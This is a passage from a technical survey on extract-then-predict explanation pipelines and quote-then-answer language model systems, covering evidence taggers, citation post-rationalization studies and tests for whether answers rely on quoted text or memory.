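This was a large advantage in their film review experiment. They had 25,000 training reviews with only a label and 1,200 with marked evidence. Their model uses BERT to predict the label, then a tagger to mark evidence for that label. The word "brilliant", for example, is more likely to count as evidence if the predicted label is positive. Accuracy is in percent:

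| System | Label accuracy | Token F1 for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 76.9 | 14.0 |
| Labels only | 93.1 | – |
| Evidence only | – | 42.6 |
| Both tasks, tagger without the label | 93.3 | 45.4 |
| Both tasks, tagger with the predicted label | 93.2 | 46.3 |
| Both tasks, tagger with the true label | 93.3 | 46.8 |

Much of the 16-point gap in label accuracy probably comes from the pipeline having less training data. It couldn't use the 25,000 reviews without marked evidence, although a designer could run its extractor on them and train the classifier on the results. The pipeline's F1 for evidence is low partly because it selected whole sentences, while annotators had marked shorter phrases.

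Giving the tagger the label improved the evidence only slightly on film reviews. On the propaganda task, the predicted label was often wrong, and replacing it with the true label raised the tagger's F1 from 41.2 to 45.0. Errors in the label now cause errors in the evidence, rather than the reverse.

The tagger can also produce evidence for a label that the model didn't choose. One review reports that critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring" but recommends it as "an enjoyable movie and a good time". The tagger can extract the first phrase for a negative label and the second for a positive one. Seeing both gives a user a fairer picture of a mixed review than seeing only one, but also shows that the tagger can find support for either label.

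Pruthi and colleagues define evidence as information that lets a user quickly verify a prediction, and do not claim that their extracts explain the model's reasoning. In "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", the word "horror" may influence a classifier because horror films tend to get worse ratings, but the evidence for a negative review is that the film lacks cohesion. If the classifier relied on "horror", the displayed evidence would not show this.

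*FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021) uses the same order for longer documents. It numbers the sentences, and a single language model outputs the label followed by the numbers of the evidence sentences, so the model can't invent a quotation, although it occasionally gives a number that doesn't exist. To fit long documents, the model encodes them in chunks and combines the results before producing an answer.

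FiD-Ex was 74.7% accurate on evidence inference, 76.9% on BoolQ and 79.8% on MultiRC. Lakhotia and colleagues compare these results with 70.8, 54.4 and 63.3 for the BERT-to-BERT pipeline, but the pipeline's scores match the macro F1 scores in *ERASER*, so the comparison mixes two measures. The difference matters most on BoolQ, where always giving the same answer scores much higher on accuracy than on macro F1. FiD-Ex also uses a newer language model with 220 million parameters, and for these results it was first trained on other question-answering data.

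On evidence inference, accuracy was 75.2% when the model read ten chunks of the document and 63.1% when it read one, both without the extra training. A full-text model that has to cut off a long report can therefore lose more accuracy than a pipeline loses through poor extraction.

FiD-Ex's evidence also agreed better with human rationales than the pipeline's did, with a token F1 of 52.1 against 46.8 on evidence inference and 59.7 against 13.4 on BoolQ. When Lakhotia and colleagues examined 50 imperfect BoolQ extracts, 30% contained all the marked evidence plus extra sentences. Another 44% were adequate without all the marked evidence, so most of these "errors" still gave the user enough to check the answer. But they consider tests of faithfulness inapplicable to their system, because its evidence is meant to support the prediction, not to show what caused it.

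The training loss in Chan and colleagues' full-text method penalizes poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The method's faithfulness is measured on the texts tested but is not guaranteed on new ones.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design in which the label comes first but the extract has to pass a test. The classifier m_p labels the full text, ŷ = m_p(x), and the extractor then looks for a mask h such that

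m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ

The same classifier must therefore give the same label from the highlighted text alone as it gives from the full text. Accuracy doesn't fall, because the label always comes from the full text.

This guarantees that the highlighted text is enough for the classifier to reach the label, but not that the classifier relied on that text when it had the whole document. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the design makes dominant selectors impossible, since the extractor acts only after the decision. But if a full-text classifier labels their film review "negative" because of "Iran", the extractor can display "disappointed", and the test succeeds if "disappointed" alone also gives "negative". The extractor hasn't influenced the label, but the user still doesn't learn about "Iran". The design avoids misleading users only if they understand that the highlight supports the decision and may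 not be its cause.

The test can also be too easy to pass. The full text always passes, and an empty highlight passes whenever the predicted label is the classifier's default. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a trivial highlight such as "nice" can pass even though the user learns nothing useful from it.

One way to get more informative highlights is to ask why the classifier chose one label over another. The user picks an alternative label and highlights text that seems to support it. If the classifier doesn't give the alternative label for that text, the user learns that the classifier doesn't treat the text as evidence for that label. If the classifier does give the alternative label, the system searches for the smallest addition to the highlighted text that changes the label back to the original prediction.

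In one example, a classifier labelled a news item about a flaw in Siemens phones "science and technology" when the correct label was "business". Given only the body of the article, it chose the correct label. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label back to "science and technology". A developer could conclude that the headline has too much influence. But the search for such words tries combinations by brute force, so it takes a lot of computation when the answer requires many words.

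The table compares the remedies. Their effects on accuracy were measured on different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The 2022 survey found almost no studies that directly compared ways of learning from human explanations.

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Does the label depend only on the displayed text and query? | Annotation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on more text | Recovers some missed evidence, at most about 7 points on trial reports | Yes, but the extract explains less as it grows | None extra |
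| Train on imperfect rationales | Fewer confident errors, but missing evidence stays missing | Yes | None extra |
| Average over candidates | Can correct a wrong first choice | Only if the display includes every candidate and its weight | None extra |
| Abstain | Higher on the queries answered, with fewer answers | Yes | Little, since irrelevant sentences can serve as examples |
| Fall back on the full text | Approaches the full-text model's on uncertain cases | No, for the cases that fall back | None extra |
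| Joint training after a separate start | Small gains with good supervision, but a risk of interlocking | Yes, with a greater risk of codes | Only what the separate start needs |
| ExPred | Shared training may improve extraction | Yes, but the extractor also learns the label | Human rationales |
| Learn from a stronger pipeline | 2.5 to 2.9 points on IMDB for small models | Yes, but the student may copy the teacher's codes | None, but a larger model |
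| Label first, then evidence | Close to the full-text model's | No | Some human rationales |
| Predict, select, verify | Same as the full-text model's | No, but the extract alone gives the same label | None |

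## Pipelines in which language models quote first and answer second

The pipelines described so far need training data for both stages. A large language model with a written instruction can now replace either stage. One call copies relevant passages from a document, and a separate call answers the question from those passages alone.

Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds documents and a language model answers from them. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists extraction and pruning as a step between the search and the answer. This step mainly shortens the text and removes distractions and is not meant to explain the answer, so a system can include it without keeping the separation between extracting and answering that faithfulness requires.

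### From a document to checked quotations

For the liraglutide question, a strict version would work like this:

1. The quoting call receives the trial report and the query, and copies out the sentences that bear on the query, or answers "none".
2. An ordinary program searches the report for each quotation and discards any that it can't find.
3. The program takes the complete sentences around the remaining quotations from the report and puts them in their original order.
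4. The answering call receives only the query and these sentences. It chooses one of the three labels or answers that the sentences don't settle the question.
5. The user sees the label and exactly the same sentences.

The answering call has to start a new conversation, because a model that continues the old one still has the whole report in its input. The pipeline should also take the quoted sentences from the report itself rather than from the model's output, because the model's copy may differ from the source in a comma or a capital letter, and the answering call could pick up a signal from such changes.

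Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept a quotation if it matches the source character for character, matches it apart from case, symbols and formatting, or matches it with an ellipsis in the middle. Allowing an ellipsis is risky because it can hide an exception. Even an exact match can mislead. The quotation "the drug reduced mortality" would pass even if the full sentence were "There is no evidence that the drug reduced mortality". Expanding each quotation to its complete sentence prevents this error.

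Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, gave an earlier statement of the design, for summaries and long answers instead of labels. Their system selects spans from the source documents, groups them into a plan with one group per output sentence, and then writes the sentences in order. It drops any selected span that it can't find in the source by string matching. Each new sentence is meant to maximize

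p(s_{i+1} | s_1, …, s_i, C_{i+1})

where s_1 to s_i are the sentences so far and C_{i+1} is the group of spans for the next one. The formula has no place for unselected text, but the actual prompts do. They contain the source documents up to the last selected span, with the selected spans marked, so this is not hard selection.

Some unselected text did get into the output. Human judges found 109 summary sentences that the selected spans didn't fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as a selected span or in the one next to it. The judges considered 79.9% of summary sentences fully supported, compared with 89.3% for a method that cites whole documents. For question answering, the figures were 94.4% with selected spans and 87.6% with whole documents. The short citations also reduced the time needed to check a text,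 from 47 to 22 seconds for summaries and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers.

### Quoting and answering in one call

Asking for the quotation and the answer together costs less than asking for them separately. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) includes a prompt that asks GPT-5.4 to quote relevant passages from hospital discharge summaries for each item on a form, then fill in the form based on those quotes. Seventeen of the items take the values "yes", "no" or "not documented".

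This only resembles a pipeline, because the model still has the entire summary when it fills in the form. It may also have selected a value before it writes the quote. Other systems are designed to choose the label first. In the evidence task of *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), a benchmark of messages between patients and their doctors, the model receives the predicted labels and must extract the shortest span that supports each one.

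Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how far an answer can go beyond its quotes. They gave 14 language models 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines, together with the relevant sections, and asked for a word-for-word quote after every claim. A program checked the quotes, and a language model judged whether they supported every point of the claim. The figures are percentages of all the claims that each model made:

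| Model | With a verbatim quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after a search for more quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

The larger models can now copy text accurately. But nearly half of claude-opus-5's claims (85.1% minus 37.1%) included details that were in the guideline sections but not in the quotes. The model may have taken these details from the unquoted text, or it may have memorized the guidelines. A separate answering call would not have received the unquoted text, so it would have had to omit the details or supply them from memory.

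A quote can also fully support a claim that the model produced without using it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources. They took a few words that the model had cited one passage for, appended them to another passage, and ran the model again. The citation moved to the other passage in 57% of cases when the model had considered that passage relevant but not cited it, and in 12% when the passage was random.

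*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth based on web pages. Without the added words, it would not have moved, because the input would have been identical to the original. This control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer, compared with 100% without the added words.

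These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the models differ and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement. Three search agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better at citing. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven points.

The test shows that citations follow surface wording, but not where an answer came from. After the change, the cartoon summary contained part of the answer, so the model could have used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can determine an answer's source from inputs and outputs alone, and instead alters the model's internal activations to find which components affect its citations. Separate calls avoid part of the problem, because the answering call never receives the unquoted passages.

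### Small filters in place of the quoting call

A small trained model can do the extraction with less computation. To build *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a BERT-like model, to keep or remove each sentence of a passage. They trained it to select the sentences that Llama-3-8B cited when answering questions from the passage.

Provence reads the question and the whole passage together, so it can keep a sentence that makes sense only beside another one, such as the definition of "group B". It gives every token a probability, applies a threshold, and keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass. It can keep any number of sentences, from none to all. In question-answering tests in several fields, it removed 50% to 80% of the text with little or no loss of accuracy, and accuracy improved on one dataset.

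Chirkova and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to write the answers in their main tests because it relies more on the passages than stronger models do. This makes the result more convincing, since a stronger model could have answered correctly from memory despite bad filtering. The filter always keeps the first sentence of each passage, which holds the page title, so that the answering model can identify the topic. The filtered text is still much longer than a typical rationale, and a user would have to read up to half of five passages to check an answer.

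The training targets have the same weakness as FRESH's. Llama-3-8B produced its citations while answering the question, so the filter may learn to select text that fits a particular answer.

Later filters vary the model and the unit of text they score. *EnComp* (2026) uses a small model that reads the full passage and scores whole sentences directly instead of adding up token decisions. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compares trained extractors with general language models on research papers. A small extractor reached a word-level F1 of 53.6 against human markings, compared with 46.9 for Mistral Small and 40.7 for a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters. The extractor scored higher because it selected less irrelevant text, but it found only 45% of the marked words, while Mistral Small found 56% and Nemotron 63%. A higher F1 may therefore be the wrong goal in a strict pipeline, because the answering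 model can ignore an extra sentence but can't recover a missing one.

*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by setting a target for how much relevant evidence the filter must keep. It uses conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold from examples with known evidence. To keep 90% of relevant snippets, for instance, it picks a score that about 90% of the relevant snippets in those examples exceed. The filter met its targets and cut the text to between a half and a third of its length. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for any single answer, and it depends on new questions resembling the examples.

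### When the answering model already has the answer

The classifiers in the older pipelines could guess from the query, but they had memorized few facts. A large language model may have been trained on the liraglutide report or articles about it. If the quoting call returns only a sentence about nausea, the answering call might still correctly output "significantly decreased". The formal guarantee would hold even though the quotation contributed nothing to the answer.

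*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what models do when the text isn't enough to answer the question. It defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Sufficiency in this sense depends only on the text and the question, unlike the sufficiency score, which depends on a model's probabilities. Checking it doesn't require the correct answer, so a system can do it before responding. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

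Leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of this, but they also found lucky guesses on yes/no questions and cases where the text supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the rest. Such high accuracy after a miss raises the overall score but makes the displayed evidence less meaningful.

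The models also gave many wrong answers when they should have declined. Adding retrieved text made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text often contained the answer.

Joren and colleagues trained a simple model to predict wrong answers from the language model's stated confidence and a rating of whether the context was sufficient. When the language model declined the riskiest questions, the share of its answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. They advise against declining every question with insufficient context, because that would discard many correct answers. This objection is weak for a system that offers its quotations as the explanation, because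 the user can't check a correct answer that doesn't follow from the quotations.

### Testing for answers from memory

Three changes to the answering call's input can reveal how much it relies on the quotations:

| Test | Change | Expected result if the answer depends on the quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Supply the query alone | The model declines or changes its answer |
| Alter | Make the quotations state a different fact | The answer changes to match |
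| Rename | Use invented names in both query and quotations | The answer stays the same |

Withholding the quotations is the simplest test, but an answer may stay the same either because the model ignored the quotations or because they agreed with what it had memorized. With three labels, some answers will also stay the same by chance. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses a related test that removes one retrieved source at a time, and it scores each source's influence separately from whether the answer and the citations are correct.

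Altering the passages can show whether a model answers from them or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gives a procedure for this. The tester finds a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and runs the model again. If the new answer contains the false value, this indicates that the model used the passages, while the original value indicates that it relied on memory. The tester discards cases where the answer contains both values or neither, and excludes questions that contain the value because the question has to stay unchanged.

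Suppose that out of 100 altered cases, 70 answers follow the change, 18 keep the original value and 12 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear cases, the share of answers from memory is 18/(18 + 70), or about 20%. If all the unclear cases also came from memory, the share would be 30%. In a two-call pipeline, the tester should alter the quotations after the word-for-word check, so that the test covers only the answering call. Altering the report would also test whether the quoting call selects the changed sentence.

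*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, shown only a question and a passage stating false facts, gave the false answer on 46%, 54% and 42% of items. Among items where the model had given a different, definite answer without the passage, the figures were 41%, 53% and 41%. So these models often didn't follow the only text they had. But the prompt didn't tell them to answer from the passage, as a pipeline's prompt would. Some of the remaining responses were refusals, including Llama's on 618 of the 5,889 questions.

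A model can also accept false evidence when there is more of it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes medical evidence in which the word "toaster" replaces the name of a treatment. After about six mentions, Qwen-2.5-7B's internal representation of "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment. The same amount of unrelated text from clinical trials did not have this effect. How often a model overrides altered text may therefore depend on how many times the text repeats the false fact, and a pipeline that passes on one sentence leaves little room for repetition.

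Renaming avoids contradicting what the model has memorized. A tester could call liraglutide "drug A" in both the query and the quotations, and the label should stay the same. *MemoReason* (2026) applied this idea to reasoning questions, replacing real people and places with fictitious ones. Of the questions that Olmo-3 7B-Think, a small reasoning model, answered correctly with real names, it got 16.9% wrong with fictitious ones. For Gemma-4 26B, the figure was 5.8%.

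These figures overstate the role of memory, because answers also change for other reasons. Of the answers that were right with fictitious names, 11.0% and 4.3% were wrong with the real ones. The gap between the two directions of change is better evidence of help from memory. It was 5.8 points for Olmo but only 1.5 for Gemma, and Gemma's gap could be chance. The gap suggested help from memory in all nine models and was statistically significant in seven.

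A model that quotes the right evidence and doesn't answer from memory may still choose the wrong label. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested how well models rated the urgency of cases from conversations with emergency patients. The models could extract relevant information when asked. But as they received more of the conversation beyond the patient's main complaint, the average log-probability of the correct rating fell by 0.74 to 1.82, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by between 0.48 and 0.16.

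### One model in both roles

Designers often use the same language model for both calls. The second call doesn't see the first call's conversation, but it uses a model with the same training and therefore the same tendencies in choosing what to quote. If the model tends to quote a cautious sentence when it predicts "no significant difference", it may also treat a cautious quotation as a sign of that label. This is label leakage, and it could occur even if nobody trained the two calls together.

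Studies disagree on whether language models can recognize their own output. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews several that found this ability. In one, researchers found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that they could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text. But in *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of them had written a text and did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the earlier findings as conflicting.

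These studies concern text that a model wrote itself. A checked quotation contains only the source's words, so the only clue that the model produced it is which passage was chosen. But leakage can occur even if the model doesn't recognize its own choice, as long as the answering call reacts to a type of sentence in the same way that led the quoting call to choose it.

Crossing two models would test for this. Suppose that models A and B each answer from their own quotations and from the other's, with these invented accuracies:

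| | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|
| A quotes | 84% | 79% |
| B quotes | 80% | 81% |

Model A scores 4 points higher when it answers from its own quotations instead of model B's, and B scores 2 points higher with its own quotations instead of A's. The average advantage is 3 points. Both comparisons are needed because A might just be better at quoting, in which case its quotations would help B as well. An advantage could still be harmless, for instance if each model quotes the amount of context it needs.

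Using a different model for the answering call keeps the result from depending on habits that only one model has, though models trained on similar text may share many of them. It doesn't prevent a dominant selector, where the quoting model effectively decides the answer, because one-sided quotations would lead any competent reader to the same conclusion.
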